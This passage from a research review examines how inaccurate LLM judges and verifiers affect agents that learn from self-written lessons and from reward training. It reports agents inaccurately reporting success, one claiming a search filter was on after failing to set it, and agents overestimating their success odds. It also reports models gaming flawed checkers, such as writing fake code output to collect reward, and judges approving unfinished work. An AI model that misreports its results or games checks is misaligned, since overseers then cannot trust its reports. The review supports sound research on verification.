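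MemGuard may tolerate wrong verdicts better because it screens out many of the attempts they approve. In the same audit, 38 of 60 wrongly approved attempts never became active memories, because their confidence or evidence scores were too low or they conflicted with other memories. Twelve influenced an action, and six of those were associated with a later failure. However, the comparison may overstate MemGuard's advantage. If the corruption changed only the labels and not the scores, MemGuard could still use the judge's original scores, while the filter had only the corrupted labels. A judge that is actually wrong will usually get the scores wrong too.

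An admission check helps little when it is too noisy. Wang and colleagues also ran MemGuard with Qwen-3.5-Plus without the check on what enters the bank. The complete system beat this version on all four benchmarks with 20% corruption, but was worse on three of them with 30%. The comparison isn't quite even, because the version without the check had uncorrupted labels everywhere else.

### When the score holds but the memory bank doesn't

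A third experiment found almost no loss in performance, but there was a drawback that could not be seen from the scores alone. *Many Steps into One* (2026) studies agents that replace a chain of reasoning steps with a stored shortcut. It tests several rules for deciding which shortcuts to keep, including two modelled on ExpeL and ACE, which count the evidence for and against each item.

With 20% noise in the verdicts, a small model's accuracy fell from 59.2% to 57.5% with the ExpeL-style rule and from 59.7% to 58.0% with the ACE-style rule. The number of spurious shortcuts in memory rose from 271 to 385 with the ExpeL-style rule and from 377 to 601 with the ACE-style rule. Both rules accept nearly every candidate, so the noise could hardly make them miss useful shortcuts and mostly added spurious ones. A stricter rule, which requires statistical evidence before it accepts a shortcut, accepted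 far fewer candidates under noise, and its spurious shortcuts fell from 0.71 per run to between 0.12 and 0.27.

ReasoningBank adds every lesson without pruning, so even with similar success rates, its memory bank would contain three times as many lessons written under a wrong verdict at 70% accuracy as at 90%. Those lessons can do harm only if the agent retrieves them in later tasks, and a sequence of 187 tasks may be too short to show whether they do.

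### Why Gaia2 and the shopping site may disagree

On Gaia2, ERL kept about 37% of its gain when accuracy fell from 100% to 70%. ReasoningBank seemed hardly affected by accuracy between 70% and 90%, though it also did best at 100%. Gains that drop just below 100% accuracy and then level off could explain both results, as could a steady decline hidden by noise. The steady decline is the better guess because the MemGuard results show one across much of the range where ReasoningBank looked flat.

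The experiments also differ in ways that could make ReasoningBank less sensitive to inaccurate verdicts. Its tasks all come from one shopping site, and the agent is tested on them while the bank grows. Knowing that "Recent Orders" leaves out old orders is useful on that site whatever the verdict was. ERL's agent could not benefit from such facts, because its test tasks used different phones.

The number of lessons an agent reads also matters. ERL's agent reads twenty guidelines, about six of them from misjudged attempts. ReasoningBank's reads at most three, all from one past task, so at 70% accuracy only about 30% of its tasks get lessons written under a wrong verdict. More guidelines had helped on Gaia2, but when Ouyang and colleagues retrieved lessons from more past tasks, success on the shopping site fell from 49.7% with one task to 44.4% with four. They suggest that the extra experiences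 bring in conflicts or noise.

Finally, ERL's wrong verdicts were the agent's own mistakes, whereas Ouyang and colleagues and Wang and colleagues flipped labels at random. Random flips fall evenly on successes and failures, regardless of the task's content. But a judge that misses one kind of mistake, such as a search that the agent forgot to sort, will probably miss it every time, and the bank will fill with lessons that present the mistake as correct. The agent will then retrieve those lessons on similar tasks. Wang and colleagues warn that MemGuard's tolerance of random noise does not guarantee that it can tolerate systematic errors.

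Real judges can make one kind of error much more often than the other. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) evaluated three models as judges of coding agents, using test results as the true outcome. On average across agents, Gemini approved 59% of failed attempts, GPT-5 mini 61% and GPT-6 Sol 37%. All three were more lenient towards more capable agents, with rank correlations between 0.85 and 0.90. If the same holds for an agent that improves through learning, its judge will become more lenient as the agent improves, which a simulation with a fixed flip rate cannot reproduce.

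Which way a judge errs seems to matter too. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) compared equally accurate judges as sources of reward for training phone agents. The results suggest that mistaking failures for successes does more harm than mistaking successes for failures. The experiment concerned training, so this may not apply to written lessons.

On the shopping tasks, a judge that errs mostly in one direction could have the same accuracy as the simulated one and still produce a very different bank. If 93 of the 187 attempts succeed, random flips at 70% accuracy send about 94 attempts to the failure prompt, including 28 that succeeded. A judge that approves every success and 60% of the failures is also 70% accurate, but it sends only about 38 attempts to the failure prompt. The other 56 failures go to the success prompt, where the model has to explain them as successes.

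## How often do agents misjudge their own outcomes, and in which direction?

The simulated judges in the noise experiments made both kinds of error equally often, but real judges usually do not. In studies that counted the two separately, judges generally mistook failures for successes more often than the reverse, though there are clear exceptions and the rates vary widely between tasks.

### Agents grading their own answers

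The simplest test is to ask a model factual questions, have it grade its own answers, and count how many wrong answers it approves. Asadolahi and colleagues did this with three models. Claude Haiku 4.5 approved 31% of its wrong answers, GPT-5.4 41%, and GPT-5.4-mini 54%, each with a 95% interval of about five points either way. They warn against ranking the models by these numbers because they did not establish the correct answers the same way for all three.

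The Haiku figure may also be too low. In one bank of 300 of its answers, Haiku had approved 144, and only 15 of those were correct. At most 285 of the 300 answers can have been wrong, and Haiku approved 129 wrong ones, so its leniency on this bank was at least 45%. The two figures can't describe the same set of answers. (In the 300-answer bank, nine out of ten "successes" were wrong, mostly because the questions were so hard for the model.)

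Asadolahi and colleagues' database agent was even more lenient. It turns questions into queries in the database language SQL, and the true outcome comes from comparing its query's results with those of a reference query. About 46% of its queries were wrong. When the agent judged its own queries, its leniency was 0.76 and its sensitivity was 0.90.

Out of 100 queries, 54 are right and 46 are wrong. The judge approves 0.90 × 54 = 48.6 of the right ones and 0.76 × 46 = 35.0 of the wrong ones. It is about 60% accurate, only six points better than approving everything, and its J is 0.14. Of the 83.6 queries it approves, 42% are wrong, the same share that Asadolahi and colleagues found in the agent's actual memory bank. With no judge, 46% of the bank would have been wrong, so the grading reduced the share of errors by only about four points.

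Accuracy is a poor guide here, so a judge with 60% accuracy may be much worse than ERL's agent, at 70%, or ReasoningBank's judge, at 72.7%. Suppose an agent succeeds on 70 tasks out of 100. A judge that approves everything is 70% accurate, but its J is 0 and 30% of the entries it approves are wrong. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.7 and a leniency of 0.3 is also 70% accurate, but its J is 0.4. It approves 49 successes and 9 failures, so only 16% of its entries are wrong. ERL's judge also had a J of about 0.4, and by the same reasoning ReasoningBank's was about 0.45.

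### What ends up in the memory bank

Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues audited the memories that ReasoningBank builds with newer models (*Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?*, 2026). They ran ReasoningBank three times on each of three WebArena sites and compared the judge's labels with the results from the benchmark's own checker. On the shopping site, with Gemini 3 Flash, 52.9% of the entries labelled as successes came from failed attempts. With GPT-5.4-mini, the figure was 59.5%.

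They also give the share of judged failures that had really succeeded, so the rest can be calculated. The counts below are approximate averages per run.

| Model and site | Judged successful | Share of these that failed | False successes | False failures | Leniency | Sensitivity | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, shopping | 96 of 187 | 52.9% | 51 | 37 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.07 |
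| Gemini 3 Flash, shop administration | 86 of 182 | 42.6% | 37 | 39 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.17 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Reddit | 32 of 106 | 30.2% | 10 | 19 | 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, shopping | 67 of 187 | 59.5% | 40 | 22 | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, shop administration | 62 of 182 | 48.1% | 30 | 30 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Reddit | 20 of 106 | 60.0% | 12 | 15 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 0.21 |

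False successes clearly outnumber false failures only on the shopping site. The two are about equal on the administration site, and false failures are more common on Reddit. A judge can reject most failed attempts and still produce a badly contaminated set of "successes". On Reddit, GPT-5.4-mini approved only about one failed attempt in seven, but 60% of the attempts it approved had failed. This happened because most attempts failed and it missed about two thirds of the real successes.

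In the shopping result with Gemini, the judge was right about 53% of the time, well below the 72.7% that Ouyang and colleagues measured on the same 187 tasks. Answering "failure" every time would have been right 56% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash is newer than the model Ouyang and colleagues used, so it is unlikely to be a much worse judge. The gap more likely comes from the checker, because ReasoningBank's published code includes its own evaluation pipeline and Hajimiri and colleagues replaced it with the standard one. If so, the two groups were partly measuring the judge against different definitions of success.

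Agent Workflow Memory writes routines only from attempts that its judge approves, but some of its routines also came from failed attempts. The share was about half on the shopping site, 42% on the administration site, and on Reddit 11% with Gemini and 19% with GPT.

A system can also store a bad lesson after a correct verdict. Agent Skill Induction, another system in the audit, turns successful attempts into small Python functions and tests each function in a fresh episode before storing it. On the shopping site, 72% of GPT-5.4-mini's functions failed on that first call. The judge assessed the episode rather than the function, and the agent often finished the task some other way. As a result, in 54% of the cases where the function failed, the judge called the episode a success, which may well have been right, and the system stored the function.

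### The checkers make mistakes as well

WebArena's checker is strict and marks some successful attempts as failures. In *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025), experts labelled 1,302 web-agent trajectories from five benchmarks. The benchmarks' checkers recognised only 55.9% of the attempts that the experts judged successful. For example, when the task is to name the national park closest to the largest city in Maine, the checker accepts "Acadia National Park" but rejects a full sentence that gives the same answer. On WebArena, GPT-4o's success rate was 42.3% according to the experts and 25.6% according to the checker.

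Checkers on other benchmarks may also err by rejecting good attempts. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a manual audit of the test scripts in OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of desktop tasks. The audit found no failed attempts among those the scripts had passed, but one reviewer found 37 good attempts among those the scripts had rejected, and another found 35.

So some of the false successes in the table above are probably real, and the true leniency is probably lower. It's hard to say by how much, because experts also disagree. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) rechecked 30 attempts that Lù and colleagues' experts had marked as successful and, using their own guidelines, judged 8 of them to be failures. Measurements against human labels avoid the checkers' worst quirks, but they still depend on what the labellers count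 as success.

### Judges against human labels

Lù and colleagues tested twelve judges against expert labels. For every judge, at least 30% of the attempts it approved had actually failed. A judge running on GPT-4o had the lowest share of these false approvals, at 30%, and it recognised 83.1% of the real successes. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones do better.

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 judges on 1,019 trajectories from web, phone and desktop tasks. Three people labelled each trajectory independently, and senior reviewers settled disagreements. The agent failed in 57% of the trajectories. A harder subset of 284 trajectories, with a 70% failure rate, consists mostly of ones the annotators had disagreed about. Each judge saw the agent's full reasoning and actions and the last five screenshots.

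| Judge | Leniency, all | Sensitivity, all | J, all | Leniency, hard | Sensitivity, hard | J, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11.1% | 91.1% | 0.80 | 30.3% | 69.8% | 0.40 |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.0% | 87.3% | 0.74 | 36.9% | 62.8% | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 20.2% | 96.6% | 0.76 | 55.6% | 86.0% | 0.30 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 12.8% | 82.5% | 0.70 | 37.6% | 48.2% | 0.11 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.8% | 80.9% | 0.68 | 35.4% | 47.7% | 0.12 |
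| GPT-5.2 | 7.8% | 73.0% | 0.65 | 22.7% | 30.2% | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 53.7% | 99.8% | 0.46 | 98.5% | 98.8% | 0.00 |

Across all the judges, false successes outnumbered false failures by three to one, and by about two to one among the strongest, partly because the judges saw more failures than successes. A few models make the opposite error more often. GPT-5.2 caught more failures than any other judge in the table, but it rejected over a quarter of the real successes.

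The full-set figures are far better than those from the memory banks. Gemini 3 Flash has a J of 0.76 on the full set, compared with 0.07 on the shopping site. GPT-5.4-mini approved 54% of its own wrong facts but only 13% of other agents' failed attempts. Models may judge their own work more leniently, but these comparisons can't show it because the evidence and labels also differed. A model grading a fact from memory has nothing new to examine, while one judging a trajectory can see screenshots, and the labels came from different sources.

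The hard set was built to expose the judges' weaknesses, so its rates aren't typical, but it shows how much the averages depend on easy cases. Opus 4.8, the most accurate judge on both sets, was right 69.7% of the time on the hard one, about as often as a judge that always answers "failure".

Replacing the model inside a judge can change the direction of its errors. Rosset and colleagues compared judges with human labels on 140 web trajectories. A judge design from the WebVoyager benchmark approved 45% of failures with GPT-4o and 10% with GPT-5.2. But the share of successes it rejected rose from 24% to 44%, so J improved only from 0.31 to 0.46. Another design, WebJudge, approved 22% of failures before the same upgrade and 7% after it, but its J fell because it now rejected 57% of successes. Rosset and colleagues' own system, the Universal Verifier, approved 1% of failures on this set and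 8% on a second set of 106, but it rejected about a third of successes on both.

People also mistake failed attempts for successes. In the second set, annotators judged each attempt on their own before seeing the Universal Verifier's reasoning. They changed 16.6% of their verdicts, nearly all from success to failure, after the verifier pointed out a mistake they had missed. Some of them may have just deferred to the verifier.

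### Why failures pass for successes

Most false successes come from unfinished tasks. In Sun and colleagues' tests, two thirds of all errors were approvals of attempts that had stopped short of the goal, and this was every judge's most common error. Lù and colleagues describe a typical case, in which a user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent put the right cereal in the cart and stopped, but the judge wrote that the agent had bought it.

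In another case, an agent tried several times to apply a search filter, failed, and then wrote in its reasoning that the filter was on. The judge repeated the claim. Sun and colleagues tested how much judges depend on this kind of text by removing the agent's reasoning and actions and leaving only the screenshots. Accuracy fell by 7.2 points on average, and 22.7% of verdicts changed. Changing which screenshots the judge saw moved accuracy by less than half a point. The text therefore helps on the whole, but a record of what the agent tried to do is weak evidence that the attempt succeeded. The judges had little else to go on when the last few screenshots didn't show whether it had.

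Hajimiri and colleagues argue that a better model wouldn't fix this, since the judges in the systems they studied never see the pages the agent visited along the way. If the agent reports a total from an order history, a judge that sees only the final page can't tell whether the agent read every page of orders or made the number up. The argument seems right for tasks of that kind but less convincing as a general limit, because the Universal Verifier searches every screenshot for evidence and approves very few failures.

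Agents often have no sign that anything went wrong. In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026), an agent that wrote code to carry out tasks in business software almost always reported success, whether its solution was right or wrong. The software raised an error when the agent misspelled a field name, but not when it broke a company policy. The paper suggests that training on code may make this worse, because a program that runs and passes its tests usually counts as a success in that training.

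Coding agents are also too optimistic when they give a probability instead of a yes or no. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 Codex, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro all overestimated their chances of success. Their true success rates were 35%, 27% and 22%, respectively. In the paper's opening illustration, the estimate is 72% before the agent writes any code and rises to 78% while it is working.

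### An early sign that the direction matters

In Reflexion (2023), an agent judged its programs by tests it had written itself and revised each program until it passed. This raised the success rate from 80% to 91% on HumanEval, a set of Python problems, but on MBPP, another set, the rate fell from 80% to 77%.

Shinn and colleagues traced the difference to the tests. Of the programs that passed the agent's own tests, 1.4% were wrong on HumanEval and 16.3% were wrong on MBPP. These figures are the share of approved programs that were wrong, not leniency. A false success did direct harm because the agent stopped and submitted the faulty program.

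Stopping too early can't be the whole explanation, because it wastes a chance to improve but doesn't make a program worse than the first attempt. For the score to fall, the agent must also have replaced some correct programs with wrong ones, which happens when a faulty test rejects good code. Also, when Shinn and colleagues ran MBPP in Rust, about the same share of passing programs was wrong, yet the success rate rose from 71% to 75%.

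## Is there a minimum accuracy below which learning fails?

There is no single minimum accuracy that a judge needs for an agent to learn from it. If a judge's errors depend only on whether the attempt succeeded, an agent can in principle learn from any judge with a positive J, given enough attempts. Even the judge on the shopping site, with a J of 0.07, would be enough. If the errors also depend on how the agent behaved, a judge can be right most of the time and still steer the agent towards worse behaviour, and more attempts won't help.

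### When errors depend only on the outcome

Suppose an agent has a way of doing a task that truly succeeds with probability *p*. The judge approves a success with probability *s* (its sensitivity) and a failure with probability *ℓ* (its leniency). The expected share of approved attempts is then

*sp* + *ℓ*(1 − *p*) = *ℓ* + (*s* − *ℓ*)*p* = *ℓ* + J*p*

For two behaviours A and B, the leniency is the same and cancels out:

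(*ℓ* + J*p*_A) − (*ℓ* + J*p*_B) = J(*p*_A − *p*_B)

The difference between two behaviours' approval rates is J times the true difference in their success rates, so it keeps the same sign as long as J is positive. At J = 0 the judge approves both behaviours equally often, and below zero it approves the worse one more often.

A judge can be wrong more often than right and still have a positive J. For example, an agent might succeed on 20% of its tasks and have a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a leniency of 0.7. The judge is only 42% accurate, but J is 0.2 and the agent can learn from the judge's verdicts. When both kinds of error are equally likely, J reaches zero at 50% accuracy.

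A smaller difference takes more attempts to detect. The noise in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of attempts, so the number needed grows roughly as 1/J². The table shows results from the formula Zeng and colleagues used, for two behaviours that succeed 60% and 40% of the time.

| Accuracy, with symmetric errors | J | 1/J² | Difference in approval rates | Attempts needed at each behaviour |
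|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0 | 1 | 20 points | 94 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 1.6 | 16 points | 149 |
| 70% | 0.4 | 6.3 | 8 points | 609 |
| 60% | 0.2 | 25 | 4 points | 2,446 |

In *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, Wang, Liu and Li (2018) proved that when success-or-failure rewards are sometimes wrong, an agent in a simple form of reinforcement learning needs at most on the order of 1/J² times as many samples as it would with true rewards. The proof assumes that the errors depend only on the true reward and that the learner knows the error rates. Some assumption about the errors is necessary, because Everitt and colleagues had already shown that every agent can be misled if there are no limits on how rewards can be corrupted.

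### When errors depend on behaviour

Suppose the calendar agent has two ways of moving an event. With behaviour A, it looks at the calendar again before it stops, so a leftover event shows up in the trajectory. With behaviour B, it stops as soon as the new event exists, and the judge sees nothing wrong. The numbers are invented:

| | True success rate | Sensitivity | Leniency | Share approved | Judge's accuracy |
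|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour A | 60% | 0.9 | 0.1 | 58% | 90% |
| Behaviour B | 40% | 0.9 | 0.6 | 72% | 60% |

The judge is 75% accurate on average, but it approves the worse behaviour more often. An ordinary audit wouldn't reveal this. With equal numbers of attempts at each behaviour, the overall leniency is 0.40 and J is 0.50, which looks slightly better than ERL's judge. J is also positive for each behaviour separately (0.8 for A and 0.3 for B). But the two leniencies differ, so they no longer cancel when the behaviours are compared, and further attempts make the agent more certain of the wrong choice.

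A sufficiently accurate judge cannot reverse the order of A and B. It can do so only by rejecting successes of A or approving failures of B. To close a true difference of Δ, those two error rates must add up to at least Δ, so the judge's error rate averaged over A and B must be at least Δ/2. An accuracy above 1 − Δ/2 therefore guarantees the right order whatever the pattern of errors. That threshold is 90% for a difference of 20 points and 97.5% for 5 points. The best judge tested by Sun and colleagues was about 90% accurate on their full set. However, these thresholds are for the worst case, in which every error favours B, and most judges' errors won't be that one-sided.

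### Randomly flipped rewards

Researchers have tested this theory most directly by training models' weights. Usually, the model attempts each question several times, a checker scores the attempts, and training makes those that scored above the question's average more likely. Subtracting the average removes the leniency term, as in the comparison of A and B.

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) trained the small model Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems. Test suites supplied the true outcomes, which the researchers randomly flipped at chosen rates. The model made eight attempts at each problem, and the researchers ran each setting five times. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the 594 validation problems on the first try.

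| J | Leniency | Sensitivity | Solved after training | Change in points | Share of full gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% | +8.0 | 100% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 18.6% | +5.8 | 73% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 16.0% | +3.2 | 40% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 14.6% | +1.8 | 23% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% | +0.6 | 8% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2% | −12.6 | |

Whether the model improved or got worse depended on the sign of J. A J barely below zero destroyed almost all of the model's ability, while above zero the gain was roughly proportional to J. Rad and colleagues argue that noise only slows learning, so training with a J of 0.5 takes about twice as many steps to reach the same result. (This is less than the factor of four given by 1/J² because their equations ignore the noise from having a limited number of attempts.) But they stopped training after two passes through the problems, so the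 experiment doesn't show whether the noisy runs would catch up.

The two settings with J = 0.3 show that false successes harm learning more than false failures here. In the equations, learning speed is proportional to J divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. When most attempts fail, a judge that approves 70% of failures adds a lot of variation to the rewards that is unrelated to success. If every problem had the starting success rate of 12.8%, learning would be about 2.3 times as fast under this formula with false failures alone as with false successes alone. The measured gains differed by a factor of 1.8.

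Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found a much smaller loss. They trained the larger Qwen3 8B on 374 Python problems and sometimes reversed the test results for the whole group of attempts at a problem. Training with true results raised the average score, mostly the share of tests passed, from 48.7% to 89.0%. The score stayed within one point of 89.0% with up to 20% of groups reversed, fell by two points at 30%, where J is 0.4, and dropped substantially at 40%. The small differences are within the uncertainty. At 20%, the 95% interval ran from 2.9 points worse than with true results to 1.8 points better. Reversing the results of individual attempts did more damage. At a rate of 10%, the best score was 86.4%, compared with 89.1% when whole groups were reversed.

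Models also differ in how much reward error they tolerate. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of errors in training rewards. In one, with the rewards for 40% of questions flipped, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, compared with 75.9% with true rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped, where J is still 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that true rewards worked best throughout, and that models tolerated bad rewards mainly on tasks they were already good at.

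An improvement under bad rewards doesn't show that the rewards taught the model anything. In another study in the survey, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for true rewards, while other model families gained little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause. Some suggest that training amplifies habits the model already had, and others that the model had seen the test problems before. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gave two versions of one model the same attempts and the same random rewards. They improved by different amounts, so the difference must have come from the models themselves.

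### Errors that share a pattern

Random errors do little harm in training because they mostly cancel. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) found in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that with 64 or more questions in a training step, a question's own attempts accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. One wrong label therefore has little effect even on its own question, because the other questions outweigh it.

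Errors that follow a common rule add up instead. Wilson and colleagues compared the expected direction of training under labels containing errors with the direction under true labels, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite. With 20% of the labels flipped at random, the estimate was 1.01, so the direction had not changed. When they flipped the same share by a rule, marking the longest correct answers as incorrect and the shortest incorrect answers as correct, the estimate fell to 0.29. With 31% flipped this way, it was −0.13, and training pushed the model slightly away from correct answers. The calendar example shows the same effect, with two behaviours in place of short and long answers.

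Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, followed such errors through whole training runs. They trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. With a correct checker, both rose from about 20% to about 90%. Random errors delayed learning but barely changed the final score. The researchers then made the checker accept any answer that contained a particular word:

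- With "Certainly", the model opened its answers with the word and otherwise reasoned mostly correctly. Accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, by Gupta and Joshi's figures.
- With "python", the model wrote something that looked like code and made up its output. Accuracy ended at 0.6%, against 85.6% with a correct checker.

The result depended on how often the rewarded pattern appeared before training and whether answers containing it were right more or less often than others, not on the checker's initial error rate. In another test, Egashira and colleagues compared a checker that accepted near misses on both sides of the correct answer with one that accepted them on only one side. The one-sided checker made fewer errors at the start but led to worse results. It accepted more wrong answers as training went on, because the model learned to produce the errors it allowed.

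False failures were less harmful than false successes, even in an extreme case. One checker rejected every answer in English, so its sensitivity was close to zero at the start. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic, with a delay. A model can learn to avoid false failures if some correct answers still earn a reward, whereas false successes let it earn rewards without being correct.

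Real judges' errors fall somewhere between random and planted. The closest thing to a measured threshold comes from *VerifyBench* (2025), which tested judges that compare an answer with a reference. According to Gupta and Joshi, judges that were 81% accurate or less left the trained model worse than it started, while those that were 92% accurate or more improved it. The judges may also have differed in the kinds of error they made, so the threshold may not apply elsewhere. Plesner and colleagues got a best score of 90.0% with real tests. When they replaced the test results with model judges, the best score was 87.1% with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 70.4% with a 4-billion-parameter one, which still achieved about half of the gain from real tests.

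A lot of wrong work passes even automatic tests. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) examined 300 bug fixes that passed their tests during an agent's training. At least 29% were wrong, and another 39% could not be classified as right or wrong.

Wrong answer keys produce another kind of patterned error, especially if they contain mistakes the model tends to make. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found no safe level of such errors, with measurable losses at error rates of 20% to 30%. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) also used the model's most common wrong answers as labels, but found that Qwen models improved on new questions even when nearly all the labels were wrong. Llama models earned high rewards in training but did worse on new questions. This difference between models makes general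 conclusions risky, since 44 of the 46 training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey used a Qwen model.

### When the model supplies its own reward

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes a way to train a model without any checker. The model answers each question many times and receives a reward for every answer that matches the most common one.

Most of these verdicts can be right even when the winning answer is wrong. Suppose the model gives 16 wrong answers, of which five agree and the other eleven are scattered. The five are wrongly rewarded, but the eleven rightly get no reward, so 11 of the 16 verdicts are correct. In an experiment reported by Gupta and Joshi, only 37% of the winning answers were correct at the start, but 92% of the rewards were correct. This training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024, a set of competition math problems, from 12.9% to 40.2%.

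Wilson and colleagues compared training on voted answers with training on true labels in otherwise identical runs. On MATH-500, voting raised the accuracy of single answers by 23.7 points, and true labels raised it by 26.2. The accuracy of the most common of 64 answers rose by only 2.6 points with voting, compared with 9.9 with true labels. Voting had mostly made the model give its most common answer more consistently.

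With longer training, that consistency becomes a problem. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that voting pushes the model's most likely answer towards certainty, whether or not it is right. Once all 16 answers are the same wrong one, voting wrongly marks them all as successes and gives the maximum reward. In one run in Gupta and Joshi's survey, the accuracy of the rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps while the reward kept rising. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports sharp declines under voting in three Qwen models.

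The most relevant training experiment for agents is in *Utilizing and Calibrating Hindsight Process Rewards via Reinforcement with Mutual Information Self-Evaluation* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which tests a method called MISE on a text game about cooking a meal. After each game, the agent reads the whole trajectory and marks every action as useful or not. These marks serve as rewards in addition to the game's own points, which are rare. Another reward, for calibration, compares the share of actions the agent marked useful with the share of the game's points it earned. This reward is highest when the two shares are within 0.1 of each other and lowest when they are 0.6 or more apart.

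| Rewards used to train Llama 3 8B | Success on test games |
|---|---|
| No training | 17.2% |
| Game points only | 24.5% |
| Game points and uncalibrated self-assessment | 25.6% |
| Game points and calibrated self-assessment (MISE) | 28.9% |
| Game points and random assessments | 19.0% |
| Game points and reversed assessments | 0.2% |

Uncalibrated self-assessment added only about one point because the agent approved of unhelpful actions. For example, it approved of checking its inventory 81% of the time, although this rarely advanced the game. Training with uncalibrated self-assessment raised inventory checks from 8.5% of its actions to 24.3%, compared with 14.3% when the self-assessment was calibrated. Calibration also raised the accuracy of the agent's judgements from 67% to 72% on 764 actions that the researchers labelled by hand. MISE needs the game's points for calibration, so it can't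 be used where the environment gives no reward.

### Why this carries over only partly to written guidelines

Weight training averages over many verdicts before it changes the weights. In Wilson and colleagues' runs, each step combined 16 attempts at each of 256 questions, or 4,096 verdicts. ERL writes each guideline from one trajectory and one verdict, so no other attempts can outweigh a wrong verdict. Collecting more attempts produces more guidelines, but the same share of them will explain an outcome that didn't happen. The 1/J² rule describes how many attempts it takes to compare behaviours, and ERL never makes that comparison. ERL also had only 244 source attempts, while telling a behaviour that succeeds 60% of the time from one that succeeds 40% of the time takes about 609 attempts at each at this accuracy.

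A judge's leniency also doesn't cancel out when an agent learns from written guidelines. In weight training, a judge that approves everything gives all attempts at a question the same score, so none is above average and the weights don't change. With the same judge, ERL would still have written 244 guidelines, 126 of them explaining failures as successes. ExpeL came closer to averaging, since it compared several trajectories and upvoted or downvoted insights based on later evidence.

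A verdict also covers a whole attempt, while a guideline usually singles out one step. A similar problem occurs in training. In *Escaping the Echo Trap*, Du, Xue and colleagues (2026) found that models trained to reflect over several rounds began repeating their earlier reflections, which the researchers attribute to rewards that apply to the whole attempt and don't show which reflection helped. In training, a step that appears in both good and bad attempts gets mixed rewards over time, which helps correct the error, but a guideline written from a single attempt isn't corrected this way.

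Systematic errors carry over more directly. If a judge never detects leftover calendar events, even a system that requires several trajectories to agree will treat the resulting lesson as well supported. During training, a model also has hundreds of steps in which to find what the judge wrongly accepts. An agent with fixed weights has no such process unless its memory bank feeds approved mistakes into later attempts.

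J = 0 is therefore not a natural threshold for written guidelines. Guidelines could start to do harm while J is still positive. This may have happened in the MemGuard experiments, where the plain filter did slightly worse than no memory even though its judge probably had a positive J. Guidelines could also still help at J = 0, because a guideline can contain correct facts about a website or tool even when the verdict behind it was wrong.

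## Why can a lesson help when the verdict behind it was wrong?

Wrong verdicts reduce the benefit of written guidelines but often don't eliminate it, for three plausible reasons. A trajectory contains facts that are true whatever the judge decided. Even a correct verdict doesn't explain why an attempt succeeded or failed, so many lessons would be flawed anyway. And agents may make so little use of their lessons that mistakes in them have little effect. This last explanation would count against the method, because agents would make little use of correct lessons too.

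### Facts that don't depend on the verdict

It is useful for an agent to know that an email tool accepts addresses but rejects names, whether or not the agent finished its task. Allard and colleagues observed that their agent's guidelines often name specific tools and explain those tools' quirks and errors. ACE's gain on AppWorld without verdicts also suggests that such facts are useful on their own.

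The record also shows how well the agent worked, and a program can measure some of this without a judge. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Feedback*, gave each attempt a loss, where lower is better:

loss = (1 − *y*) + (1 − *PQ*)

Here *y* is 1 if the attempt truly succeeded and 0 if it failed. *PQ*, the process quality, is e^−(*ℓ* + *v* + *r* + *e*), computed from four penalties:

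- *ℓ* is positive if the attempt took more steps than the average attempt at the same task, and reaches 1 for the longest.
- *v* is the share of actions that were invalid.
- *r* is roughly the share of actions that merely repeated the ones just before.
- *e* is larger the earlier the first error came. It is 1 − *t*/*T* for an error at step *t* of *T*, and 0 if there was none.

For example, an attempt of average length with 20 steps and one invalid action, at step 10, has penalties of 0, 0.05, 0 and 0.5, so its *PQ* is 0.58. The loss is 0.42 if the attempt succeeded and 1.42 if it failed.

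The system attempts each task several times, with and without retrieved lessons. It uses the loss to choose which attempts to write lessons from, and it credits a lesson if attempts with that lesson had a lower loss. Zhang and colleagues then removed the process term and used the true outcome alone. The table shows success rates on ALFWorld's two test sets.

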